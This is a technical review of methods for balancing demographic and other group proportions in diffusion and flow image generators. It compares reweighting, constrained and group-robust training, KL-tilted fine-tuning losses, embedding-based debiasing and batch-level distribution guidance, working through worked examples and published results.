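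Constraints that switch off once they are met are useful for someone who wants to protect many groups without knowing in advance which ones need help. However, the constraints Khalafi and colleagues used in their minority experiments never switch off, because their thresholds are zero and the loss never reaches zero.

Another weakness of weights computed from counts is that they stay fixed during training, even if the network learns men's faces badly and generates only 40% men. A constraint's multiplier can keep rising until the model meets the constraint, but this helps only if the constraint measures the right thing.

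### A limit on loss is not a limit on share

A user who wants half men can write that down directly. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if image $x$ shows a man and 0 otherwise. Smith and colleagues define a constraint of this kind as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[h(x)\big]=0.5$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the model's images. Checking it means generating images and classifying them, which is slow during training and brings in the classifier's errors. A limit on the denoising loss avoids both problems. It can also detect some failures that a share can't. A model that gave half of its output to one man's face would satisfy the equation above perfectly, but it would have a high loss on photographs of other men.

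A group's share has very little effect on its loss compared with everything else that makes the group easy or hard to predict. Raising the proportion of men from 10% to 50% lowers their loss by only 1.6 nats per image, which is tiny when spread over thousands of pixel values. Slightly more varied hairstyles or backgrounds in images of men could easily outweigh that reduction, and the program would then generate too many men to compensate.

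Using a diffusion model trained on FFHQ, a dataset of real faces, Vérine and colleagues found a persistent gap between the denoising losses for men and women across noise levels. FFHQ is 44% male and 56% female, so the difference in shares would explain only about 0.24 nats per image. Most of the gap probably reflects how hard the faces are to predict, so a method that responds to it would mainly correct for difficulty.

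Memorisation causes the opposite error. The published training loop measures the men's loss on the same photographs it trains on. If the network memorises some of them, their loss falls although the model generates no more men than before. Suppose memorisation lowers the measured divergence by 0.5 nats. A limit of $\ln 2$, which should require 50% men, would then accept a model with

$$m=e^{-(0.693+0.5)}\approx30\%$$

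men. Updating the multiplier with photographs that the network never trains on would prevent this particular error, at the cost of setting aside some of the rare group's images.

### What the trade-off is optimal for

Khalafi and colleagues argue that their method improves on importance weighting because it strikes an "optimal trade-off" between fitting the original data and following the distribution the user wants. The mixture theorem shows that the trade-off is optimal only in the sense that, among all models that meet the thresholds, the constrained one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, biased data. Different thresholds give different optimal models, and the theorem provides no way to choose the thresholds.

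With two groups, weighting gives exactly the same trade-off as a constraint. Raising the importance weights to the power 0.5 makes each man's photograph count three times as much as each woman's and gives 25% men. A constraint with a threshold of 1.386 nats gives the same percentage, with a multiplier of 0.2. If the network is perfect, every partial correction with weights produces the optimal model for some threshold.

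With more groups the results can differ, though perhaps not by much. For the four CelebA groups, weights with an exponent of 0.5 would produce shares of 35.6%, 28.4%, 17.7% and 18.4%. An even split has a divergence of 0.0438 nats from these shares, and the data has a divergence of 0.0389. If the user instead sets a single constraint, limiting the divergence from a balanced reference set to 0.0438 nats, the optimal model is 0.0384 nats from the data, an improvement of about 1%. Fixed weights could produce the same mixture once someone had calculated it.

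It's also unclear why a user should want to stay close to the biased data. The optimal mixture differs from the data only in the proportion of each group, so someone who wants half the images to show men gains nothing from a compromise with the original 10%. The objective makes more sense for someone who wants to guarantee a group a minimum share and otherwise leave the proportions alone.

The experiments can't show whether the claim is true. They compare constrained training only with ordinary training. Also, when the thresholds were set to zero, the balance between the two aims depended on a penalty the researchers had to choose.

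### When no fixed weights work

A network of limited capacity can break the equivalence between constraints and weights. Suppose training can produce only three models, with these losses:

| Model | Loss on men | Loss on women |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a weight of $w$ on men and $1-w$ on women, the weighted losses are $1-w$ for A, $w$ for B and 0.6 for C. For any $w$, A or B has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects C. But C is the only model that keeps both losses below 0.7. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows more generally that, for non-convex models such as neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that give the lowest worst-group loss. It calls weighting by inverse group size a heuristic and reports a language task on which the heuristic failed.

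This is the best theoretical argument for a constraint over fixed weights, but it doesn't show that learned multipliers would reach C. The constrained loop also minimises a weighted sum at any moment, so its multiplier could oscillate between values that favour A and ones that favour B.

A more flexible network removes the problem. If the losses are KL divergences, a model that drew half its images from A and half from B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each group, because KL divergence is convex. That is lower than C's loss on both. The theorems of Khalafi and colleagues assume a network flexible enough to come close to such mixtures, so fixed weights should do nearly as well as constraints where the theorems' guarantee is strongest.

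### Training on the worst-served group

Group-robust training also learns its weights from losses. It tries to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest one. The algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses and scales each training update accordingly. One can write the same goal as a constrained problem:

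$$\min\;\tau\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \ell_i\le\tau\quad\text{for every group } i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss of group $i$. Instead of choosing a threshold, the program lowers a shared one, $\tau$, as far as it can.

Equal losses don't imply equal shares. With a perfect network and two groups that don't overlap, the likelihood losses are equal when

$$\frac{m}{1-m}=e^{\,h_M-h_W}$$

where $h_M$ and $h_W$ are the differential entropies of men's and women's photographs. If the women's photographs had just 2 nats more entropy, the model would generate 12% men, hardly more than the base model's 10%. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), which studies classifiers, warns of a related weakness. Concentrating on the worst group can fail when some groups are noisier than others, since a group with a lot of noise keeps a high loss however long it trains. The paper proposes training instead on the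 group that most reduces the loss of all groups together.

Vérine and colleagues ran the closest published experiment to the missing comparison: they adapted group-robust training to diffusion models and compared it with weighting. Their program keeps a running average of each group's loss at each noise level and trains on the group with the higher average at that level. They choose the group separately for each noise level because the group with the higher loss can change from one level to another. The running average stops the choice from flipping with every batch.

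The researchers fine-tuned two versions of a published FFHQ model, VP and VE, which differ in how they add noise and set up the denoising network. The table shows the gaps between men and women, in percentage points for precision and recall and in FID units for the last column. The "Conditional" model takes gender as an input.

| Model and training | Precision gap | Recall gap | FID gap |
|---|---|---|---|
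| VP, original | 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.34 |
| VP, conditional | 1.6 | 6.8 | 0.08 |
| VP, weighted | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| VP, group-robust | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| VE, original | 2.1 | 4.4 | 0.35 |
| VE, conditional | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| VE, weighted | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| VE, group-robust | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

Group-robust training had the smallest gaps between groups in precision and recall on both the VP and VE models, but part of its gain on VP came from lower recall for the group that had been doing better. The conditional model had the smallest FID gap on VP, and the weighted model had the smallest on VE. All three methods narrowed the gap in denoising loss on VP, but the conditional model's recall gap grew from 4.2 to 6.8 points, so a smaller gap in training loss does not reliably indicate a smaller gap in the generated images.

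These results suggest that weights learned from losses can equalise quality better than fixed ones, but they provide little evidence about proportions. The table measures only quality, and Vérine and colleagues state that group-robust training can't enforce target shares without rejection sampling. The data was also nearly balanced, so weighting had little to correct. For an even target, the correct weights would be about 1.14 for men and 0.89 for women. Group-robust training also has no separate threshold for each group, so the experiment doesn't test the method of Khalafi and colleagues.

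The main differences between the methods are these:

| Method | Inputs | Extra cost | Guarantee on shares | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from counts | Group label for every image | Smaller effective sample | Exact with a perfect network | Noisy training for very rare groups |
| Weights from a density ratio | Unlabelled reference set | Training a discriminator | Exact if the ratio is also exact | Biased images get almost no weight |
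| Resampling training images | Group label for every image | Almost none | Same as weights from counts | Copying of rare images |
| Selecting generated images | Attribute classifier | Five images per image kept in the running example | Exact for the classifier's labels | Wrong labels; flawed images stay flawed |
| Constrained training | Labelled minority images and thresholds | An extra batch per group, plus tuning | Mixture that depends on the thresholds | Wrong shares if a group is unusually hard or easy |
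| Group-robust training | Group labels | Tracking each group's loss | None | Worse images for the better-served group |

### The missing head-to-head test

No published experiment appears to compare constrained training with reweighting or resampling on the same diffusion model. A fairly simple test could use the running example, with 9,000 women and 1,000 men taken from a labelled collection of faces. Every method would use the same photographs, network and number of training images, and the constraint set would consist of men already in the main dataset.

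The test needs six versions of the model:

- ordinary training
- weights of 5 and 0.556
- balanced batches
- constrained training with a learned multiplier
- the constrained loop with the multiplier fixed at the learned value from the start
- group-robust training

The most informative comparison is between the learned and the fixed multiplier, because those two models would differ only in whether the multiplier changed during training. If they generated the same shares and equally good faces, the constraint would be just a way of choosing a weight. If the learned multiplier did better, changing the multiplier during training would itself help, which the theory for perfect networks doesn't predict.

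Each method should also run at several strengths, as Kim and colleagues did when they plotted bias against FID. Quality should be measured separately for men and women, because overall scores could hide a failure in one group. When Vérine and colleagues added noise to the men's images and duplicated some of them, overall recall was 60%, but recall was 1.5% for men and 91% for women. Generating ten thousand images per model would give a margin of error of about one percentage point on the share of men, not counting classifier error. Repeating the experiment with only 100 men, and checking for copied photographs, would show which method works best for a very rare group.

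The weights of 5 and 0.556 each take a single division to calculate, whereas finding a good loss threshold or relaxation penalty may take several complete training runs. A fair test would therefore give every method the same total number of runs, including those used for tuning.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Khalafi and colleagues needed two to three hours for each face model. At that rate, five runs of each of the six versions would take 60 to 90 hours at a single strength.

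## Fine-tuning a trained model to meet target proportions

Most people who want to correct bias in an image generator have the trained model but not its training images. When they fine-tune it, they have to use the base model's own images as the standard for what a good face looks like. They aim to change each group's share of the generated images and as little else as possible.

### The closest balanced model

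Smith and colleagues turn this aim into an optimisation problem. Let $p_{\text{base}}$ be the distribution of the base model's images, $h(x)$ the same label as before (1 for a man, 0 otherwise), and $h^*$ the target share of men. The task is to find, among all distributions with the right share, the one closest to the base model:

$$\min_p\; D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[h(x)]=h^*$$

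The solution follows from the split of the divergence into group shares and images within the groups. With $h_b$ for the base model's share of men, and $M$ and $W$ for the distributions within the two groups,

$$D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\underbrace{h^*\ln\frac{h^*}{h_b}+(1-h^*)\ln\frac{1-h^*}{1-h_b}}_{\text{shares}}+\underbrace{h^*D(p_M\,\|\,p_{\text{base},M})+(1-h^*)D(p_W\,\|\,p_{\text{base},W})}_{\text{images within the groups}}$$

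The constraint fixes the first part. In the running example it is $0.5\ln 5+0.5\ln(5/9)\approx0.511$ nats, so no balanced model can be closer to the base model than that. The second part is zero only if the new model has the same distribution of images as the base model within each group. The closest balanced model therefore keeps those distributions and multiplies the base model's density by the importance weights, 5 for images of men and 0.556 for images of women.

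A single formula covers both factors:

$$p(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\alpha h(x)}}{Z},\qquad \alpha=\ln\frac{h^*(1-h_b)}{(1-h^*)\,h_b}$$

This is exponential tilting. Here $\alpha=\ln 9\approx2.197$, so an image of a man gets a factor of 9 and an image of a woman a factor of 1. The constant $Z=0.1\times9+0.9=1.8$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and dividing the two factors by it gives 5 and 0.556 again. With several constraints, the solution has the same form, with one $\alpha$ for each. The target must lie strictly inside the range the base model can reach. A target of 100% men would need an infinite $\alpha$.

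Rejection sampling produces the same distribution by discarding four out of every five images. Fine-tuning requires extra computation only once, and generating each image afterwards takes no more computation than before.

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that there is no standard way to measure closeness to a base model and that different measures lead to different target distributions, so the choice of KL divergence matters. If closeness meant altering the images as little as possible, the closest balanced model would turn the women's faces that need the smallest changes into men's faces. The new men's faces would look like slightly altered women's faces rather than the men's faces the base model already generates.

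### A reward for each image of a man

With KL divergence, Moitra and colleagues note, fine-tuning for a reward also leads to a tilted distribution, the base density times an exponential of the reward. One can therefore read $\alpha$ as a reward that the model earns for every image of a man. The size of the reward determines the share:

| Reward per image of a man | Resulting share of men |
|---|---|
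| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2.197 | 50% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 94% |

The right reward, 2.197 in this example, depends on the base share, so it changes with the prompt. If the model generated 7% men for "nurse" and 95% for "surgeon", an even split would require rewards of 2.59 and −2.94 for generating men. Using the same positive reward for both prompts would raise the share of men among surgeons above 95%.

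Estimating $\alpha$ requires a sample of images from the base model. For one group, counting the men and putting their share into the formula is enough. Smith and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is about $1/\big(N h_b(1-h_b)\big)$ for $N$ images. With 1,000 images and a true share of 10%, a perfectly tilted model would usually produce between 45% and 55% men. With a true share of 1%, the range would be roughly 35% to 65%.

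### The penalty loss and the reward loss

A real network can't multiply densities directly, so Smith and colleagues fine-tune it with one of two losses. The first, which they call the relax loss, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$L_{\text{relax}}(\theta)=\big\|\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[h(x)]-h^*\big\|^2+\beta\,D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model during fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs to move away from the base model. For a perfectly flexible network, the minimum is again a tilted distribution, but with a smaller $\alpha$ than the target requires. Solving their equation for it in the running example gives:

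| $\beta$ | Share of men | Divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 49% | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 49.9% | 0.51 |

The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, but a very small $\beta$ makes the optimisation harder, so choosing $\beta$ in practice requires trying several values.

Even when a model is perfectly balanced, a batch of 100 images typically misses the 50% target by about five percentage points by chance. Because the penalty squares this gap, a miss in either direction looks like a violation. The program therefore subtracts an estimate of how much chance alone contributes to the squared gap.

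The reward loss uses the estimate of $\alpha$ instead:

$$L_{\text{reward}}(\theta)=D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\hat\alpha\,h(x)\big]$$

Apart from a constant, this loss is the divergence between the model and the tilted distribution, so minimising it moves the model directly towards the solution. It has no $\beta$ to tune. Smith and colleagues recommend trying it first if computing time is limited, although the relax loss with a well-chosen $\beta$ reduced the error more reliably.

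For both losses, the program generates a batch of images, labels them, and makes each image more or less probable according to how its contribution compares with the rest of the batch. The labels can come from any source because the method doesn't need to pass gradients through the classifier. However, the program must compute each sample's probability under the model. For a diffusion model, this is impractical for the finished image alone, so the method uses the whole denoising path, whose probability is the product of simple Gaussian probabilities for its steps.

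### Many constraints and rare groups

To find the limits of the two losses, Smith and colleagues tested them on artificial data with a known exact solution. In one test, a diffusion model generated points with $k$ independent yes-or-no attributes, each present half the time, and the target was 80% for every attribute. Both losses worked with fewer than ten attributes. Above about 30, the reward loss usually failed before fine-tuning began, because no estimate of $\alpha$ existed. The estimate has to reweight a finite sample from the base model so that every attribute reaches 80% at once, and with enough attributes no set of weights can do that.

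The relax loss skips this estimate. It removed most of the error with up to 1,000 attributes, but it moved the model further from the base model than necessary, and the excess grew with the number of attributes. Skipping the estimate doesn't fully explain why the relax loss did better than the reward loss, since it still did better when the researchers gave the reward loss the exact $\alpha$.

The condition is easier to meet for demographic groups that don't overlap, because an estimate requires only one image from each group in the sample. Using 24 combinations of gender, race and age would therefore not in itself make the reward loss unusable, but a combination that the base model almost never generates would be a problem.

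Rare groups are difficult for both losses because the model learns only from images it generates itself. A batch of 100 images contains about ten men if men make up 10% of the output, but if they make up 0.1%, nine batches in ten contain none and provide no information about how to generate more. In a simulation that aimed to halve a rare group's share, both losses removed 80% to 90% of the error when the group started at 1%, and about half when it started at 0.1%. Another simulation aimed to raise a rare group to 80% of the output. This worked from starting shares as low as 0.1%. Below that, the relax loss succeeded in some runs and had no effect in others, and the reward loss did not change the model. Larger batches would probably help.

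The only practical test on a diffusion model used Genie2, which designs protein structures but generates too few of certain shapes. Fine-tuning it with the relax loss and 99 constraints took 48 hours on one H100 GPU. This cut the model's distance from the mix of shapes in natural proteins more than fourfold, though more of the designs failed a plausibility check. The result supports using the method to apply many constraints to a diffusion model, but it isn't evidence of how the method affects generated images of faces.

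### Six kinds of wild animal

The animal test by Smith and colleagues used TarFlow, a normalizing flow with 463 million parameters. A normalizing flow generates images by passing noise through an invertible network. It can compute the exact probability of each image, which makes it a more convenient case than a diffusion model. The model generated images of wild animals, and the target was an equal share of six kinds. A GPT model labelled the images.

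| | Lion | Leopard | Cheetah | Tiger | Wolf | Fox | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 26.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 22.5% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| Base model | 35.9% | 27.0% | 17.5% | 12.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 22.5% | 16.7% | 10.9% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 8.3% |
| Target | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |

The base model's images were more imbalanced than its training data, with less than a third of the expected number of foxes. Fine-tuning can correct such errors, but balancing the training photographs might not.

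With the relax loss, the total variation from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101. Wolves and foxes came close to the target, but tigers moved away from it. The score seems to leave out the table's last column, "none of these". Treating that column as a seventh group with a target of zero gives about 0.15, so fine-tuning roughly halved the error by that measure. The reward loss barely changed the shares.

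The images outside the six kinds came mostly from damage to the model, but the constraint may have encouraged them. It covered only five of the six animals and left cheetahs as the remainder, because the base model almost always generated one of the six. Once the model started generating house cats and dogs, those images could take up the cheetahs' share without violating the constraint.

FID rose from 15.9 to 21.0 after fine-tuning, and the samples include blended animals. Both suggest that fine-tuning damaged the images, although in theory it should have left the images of each animal unchanged. The two FID scores are not strictly comparable, because the base model was scored against the original photographs and the fine-tuned model against a balanced version of them, but each reference set had suitable proportions for its model.

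Rejection sampling from the base model would have avoided the damage. The rarest animal made up 2.6% of the base model's output, so rejection sampling would have had to generate about 6.5 images for each one kept. Fine-tuning used 12,800 images (50 steps of 256) and took three hours on one graphics card. Counting only generated images, fine-tuning needs fewer than rejection sampling to produce more than about 2,300 usable images. The real break-even point is higher because fine-tuning also requires gradient computations and a search for a good $\beta$.

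### Assigning target groups within a batch

An earlier method works on text-to-image diffusion models directly. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, decide for each generated image which group it ought to belong to, and then train the model to move it there. The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Generate a batch of images and have a classifier estimate the probability of each group for each face.
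2. Draw a list of groups at random from the target distribution, one for each image.
3. Match the list to the images so that the total change in the classifier's probabilities is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem.
4. Average the matching over many random lists, which gives each image a probability of being assigned to each group.
5. Give each image its most likely group as a training target, and skip images for which that probability is below a threshold.

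Suppose a batch of ten doctors contains one man and nine women, and the target is an even split. The program ranks the faces from most to least masculine by the classifier's scores. A face gets the label "man" whenever a list of ten labels drawn at random from the target contains at least as many men as the face's rank. The probability of this is 99.9% for the top face, 83% for the fourth, 62% for the fifth and 38% for the sixth. With a threshold of 80%, the program would train the top four faces to be men and the bottom four to be women, and leave the middle two alone. A fixed list of five men and five women would label those two as well, although a slight change in the classifier's scores could swap their labels.

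The loss also includes two terms that limit unwanted changes to the images. The first compares each image with the one the original model generates from the same noise, using CLIP and DINO, a network trained on images without text. This term is weaker for faces that have to change group. The second keeps each face close to the most similar face in a collection of real photographs.

These terms serve the same purpose as KL divergence in Smith and colleagues' method, but they favour a different result. The images of women that the classifier scores as most masculine become images of men, keeping as much as possible of the original pose, clothing and background. This resembles the transport version of closeness more than the tilted distribution. Users may want this for a prompt like "doctor", where the setting should stay the same, but it does not guarantee that the new men are as varied as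 the men the base model already generated.

### Getting a gradient through the sampler

Training on finished images requires backpropagating a gradient from the classifier through every denoising step. Shen and colleagues found the exact gradient useless. In a test with a simple target image, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations. Each step's output is the next step's input, so the gradient contains long products of derivatives, and the products for the noisiest steps become very large and erratic.

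Their solution drops those products. It treats the noisy image at each step as fixed, computes only how the network's prediction at that step affects the result, and weights all steps equally. The adjusted gradient is not the true gradient of the loss, but training with it reduced the loss in their tests. They also used a sampler that needs only about 20 steps, which saves memory.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

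The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on prompts for 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They adjusted only the text encoder, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their bias score is the average difference between the shares of two groups. A gender score of 0.67 means roughly an 84/16 split toward either gender.

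| Model | Gender bias | Race bias | Bias over combinations | Match with the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Corrected for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Corrected for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Corrected for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The best of four earlier methods reached a gender score of 0.47. Part of the remaining 0.23 is sampling noise, because even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 on the 60 images used per prompt. Correcting gender did not improve racial balance, and correcting race made gender balance slightly worse.

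The images match the prompt as well as they did before fine-tuning, which suggests that they still show the right occupations, but this match doesn't measure how realistic or varied the faces are.

Shen and colleagues found that the gender bias score depended little on which part of the model they trained. Training five tokens placed before the prompt gave 0.24, training the denoising network gave 0.22, and training that network together with the text encoder gave 0.17. But training the denoising network spoiled skin texture, and the model learned to generate faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and people would assign to the other. They therefore recommend training the text encoder or the prompt tokens. Any loss that passes gradients through a classifier has a serious weakness, because the optimiser can exploit the classifier's mistakes. A bias score from a similar classifier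 may then improve without a matching change in what viewers see.

The target can be an uneven split. The target in one experiment was 25% older people (roughly 40 and over), along with balanced gender and race. The original model generated 20.2% older people, and correcting only gender and race unintentionally lowered this to 14.7%. With the age target added, the average was 24.8%, and the variation between occupations shrank to about a third of what it had been. Adding the age target did not worsen the gender and race scores.

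### Moving the text embedding

*LightFair* avoids both the classifier and the gradient through the sampler. It builds on an observation about CLIP, which represents texts and images as points in the same space. The point for "CEO" lies closer to the centre of the points for images of male CEOs than to the centre for female CEOs, and the reverse is true for "nurse". Across 80 occupations, gender bias in the generated images tended to be stronger when the two distances differed more.

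The method therefore fine-tunes the text encoder, again with LoRA, until the distances are equal. Let $s_i$ be the cosine distance between the prompt's point and the centre of group $i$'s images, $\bar s$ the average of these distances and $K$ the number of groups. The main term of the loss is their standard deviation:

$$\ell_o=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(s_i-\bar s\big)^2}$$

A second term makes images of each group match their own prompts ("female doctor", "male doctor") equally well, and a third keeps the neutral prompt near the centre of all the images. The method first gives more weight to the parts of each image that match the text, so that objects such as desks and doors don't shift the centres.

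During generation, the model uses the original text encoder for the early denoising steps and the corrected one for the later steps. Early steps are thought to set the coarse layout, which has little to do with gender or race, while later steps add the details that show them. The switch protects image quality, but it can only work if the early steps have not already determined whether the image shows a man or a woman.

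*LightFair* reports the best debiasing results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a quarter of the training burden, with virtually no extra computation during generation. The lower training burden is plausible because the loss needs only the text encoder and a set of precomputed centres.

However, equal distances are a less direct goal than equal shares. The paper proves that the two are equivalent under certain assumptions, but the denoising network has learned associations of its own. In a test with six occupations, it amplified the differences that came from the text encoder. If it also produces one group more often when the text is neutral, equal distances will not give equal shares, and the loss will not reveal the error because it doesn't count generated images. It is also unclear how to target a 25% share for a group, because the loss doesn't specify which unequal distances would produce it.

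### Thresholds on average rewards

Khalafi and colleagues return to the KL formulation in their 2025 work on alignment. Where their earlier method trains a model from scratch under constraints, this one fine-tunes a finished model and sets a minimum for the average of each reward:

$$\min_p\;D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r_i(x)\big]\ge b_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

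In the running example, if the reward is 1 for an image of a man and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.5, this gives the same solution as before. The dual variable $\lambda$ replaces $\alpha$, and its optimal value is 2.197. As in the earlier method, the threshold is only a minimum, so an even split may need a constraint for each group.

Khalafi and colleagues find the multipliers with a primal-dual algorithm like the one in their earlier method, but with average rewards in place of losses. With perfect fine-tuning and a step size of 2, the share of men in the running example would rise from 10% to 20%, 31%, 40% and 45%, and continue towards 50%. Because this constraint applies to the share itself, it avoids the distortions caused by a limit on the denoising loss.

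If the reward is a yes-or-no label, fine-tuning multiplies the probability of every image of a man by the same factor. Many classifiers return a probability instead, and using it as the reward also changes which images are likely within each group. With a multiplier of about 2.2, the factor for a man's face that scores 0.99 would be nearly twice the factor for one that scores 0.70. The model would generate more men, but disproportionately men with faces the classifier scores as typically male. A weakly trained model could meet an average of 0.5 by generating ambiguous faces that all score 0.5. Shen and colleagues avoid that failure by giving each image a definite target group.

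Khalafi and colleagues report that, in image-generation tests, their models satisfied the constraints and did better than models trained with equal weights on all the rewards. Equal weights are a weak baseline for meeting target group proportions, because counting the base model's images in each group gives the right weights. The tests did not try to balance demographic groups, so the method's effect on bias and face quality remains unmeasured.

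Smith and colleagues compared their losses with a generalised version of this algorithm on artificial data. The algorithm did better than the relax loss in one of the two tests with rare groups and worse in the other, and the two performed about equally well with many constraints. It also adds another setting to choose, which is how often to update the multipliers. On this evidence, a learned multiplier is a reasonable alternative to a fixed penalty but not a clear improvement.

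### Prompts outside the training list

Fine-tuning is of little use if it reduces bias only on the training prompts, because nobody can list everything users will type. Shen and colleagues tested their model on 50 occupations that were not used in fine-tuning, and the large drop in bias there is evidence that the correction transfers. But the test prompts had the same wording as the training prompts, "a photo of the face of a…", with only the occupation changed.

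On 40 prompts from a web collection, such as a request for an oil painting of a philosopher reading, the corrected model scored 0.32 for gender imbalance. The best earlier methods scored 0.51, but the corrected model had reached 0.16 with the familiar wording. The correction for race transferred much less well, with the imbalance score falling only from 0.39 to 0.30, compared with a fall from 0.42 to 0.09 with the familiar wording. A user who writes natural prompts would therefore still see most of the original racial imbalance.

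The correction carried over better to pictures of several people. With prompts for two people, the gender score over all faces fell from 0.43 to 0.18 and the race score from 0.45 to 0.15. The results for three people were similar.

Adding more kinds of prompt to the training list helps, but more for some attributes than others. When Shen and colleagues included sports, the race score for sports prompts fell from 0.38 to 0.11, but the gender score fell only from 0.56 to 0.37.

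Fine-tuning on some prompts can also make the outputs for others less balanced. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Gemma 2, to write children's stories with equal numbers of male and female characters in eight professions. When they tested six other professions, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. An image model may generalise differently, but the mechanism would be the same. If fine-tuning raises the probability of women in every profession, those in which women were already the majority become less balanced.

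## Steering proportions while images are being generated

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and pushes its images towards the target proportions while they are still partly noise. The push has to act on a batch of images together, because a single image can't show whether the proportions are wrong. In the running example, a batch of ten contains nine women and one man on average, so about four images must change from women to men. The number varies between batches, as about 35% contain no men and need five changes, while 7% contain three or more and need at most two.

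The program also has to choose which women to change, and it has to act early, because a late push has to alter a face that has already formed. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) points out that the coarse content of an image, including a person's gender, forms in the first part of the denoising process.

### Shifting a batch through the network's internal features

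*Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called distribution guidance. It uses the narrow middle layer of the denoising network, a U-Net, which compresses the noisy image down to that layer and then expands it again. A single linear layer can predict gender from the middle layer's activations, even when the image is noisy.

To train this small predictor, the researchers took 2,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, and labelled them with an existing attribute classifier. They ran the sampler in reverse on each photograph to obtain its activations at every noise level, then fitted the linear layer to the labels. During generation, each denoising step goes as follows:

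1. The first half of the network processes the whole batch and produces activations $h_i$ for each image $i$.
2. The predictor gives each image a probability $s_i$ of showing a man. The average over the batch, $\hat p$, is the estimated share of men.
3. The program computes the distance $\mathcal L$ between $\hat p$ and the target (they use a chi-square distance).
4. It shifts the activations in the direction that reduces the distance: $h_i\leftarrow h_i-\kappa\,\nabla_{h_i}\mathcal L$, where $\kappa$ sets the strength.
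5. The second half of the network turns the shifted activations into a noise prediction, and the sampler continues as usual.

The gradient determines which women change. For a linear predictor with weights $v$ and a batch of $N$ images, it is

$$\nabla_{h_i}\mathcal L=\frac{\mathcal L'(\hat p)}{N}\;s_i(1-s_i)\,v$$

Every image moves in the same direction, but by different amounts. The factor $s_i(1-s_i)$ is 0.25 for a face with a 50% probability of being a man and 0.0099 for one with a 1% probability, so the first face is pushed about 25 times as hard. The faces that become men are therefore mostly those that require the least change.

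An alternative is to pick five images at random, assign them the label "male" and guide each one separately. Standard classifier guidance follows the gradient of $\log s_i$, which is $(1-s_i)\,v$. The factor $1-s_i$ is 0.5 for the ambiguous face and 0.99 for the clearly female one, so guidance pushes hardest on the faces that need to change most. Parihar and colleagues call this method sample guidance and found that it distorted faces, especially at high strength.

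The researchers generated 10,000 faces with each method. Their bias scores for the unguided model under different targets are consistent only if the score is the gap between one group's share and its target. The shares in the table, which all had a target of 50%, can therefore be calculated from the scores, assuming that no method overshot. The "Black" group includes all darker-skinned faces because the experiment used only two racial categories.

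| Method | Men | FID | Black | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 32% | 54.6 | 17% | 60.0 |
| Guidance with an ordinary image classifier | 31% | 52.1 | 12% | 93.4 |
| Sample guidance | 39% | 51.5 | 32% | 56.5 |
| Distribution guidance | 45% | 50.3 | 39% | 52.4 |

Distribution guidance came closest to the target and had the lowest FID. Part of the improvement in FID comes from the better shares, because the reference set was balanced. Distribution guidance fell short of more ambitious targets, reaching about 63% men when the target was 80% and about 58% Black faces when the target was 90%. These shares are averages of classifier probabilities, so an ambiguous face counts as half a man. Assigning each face a single label may give somewhat different shares.

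The predictor trained on CelebA-HQ did not work for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the researchers trained a new one on 10,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion. With the new predictor, steering the batch as a whole lowered the bias score from 0.355 to 0.015 for doctors and from 0.235 to 0.093 for firefighters. Sample guidance did almost as well, lowering the scores to 0.021 and 0.097, and its FID was within about one point. Batch steering had a clear advantage only for the face model.

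One test suggests that the steered faces are useful for training classifiers, as well as correctly labelled. Parihar and colleagues trained a race classifier on 10,000 white faces and 1,000 Black ones, then added 9,000 generated Black faces. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 91% for Black men and from 76% to 91% for Black women, and fell by about two percentage points for white people.

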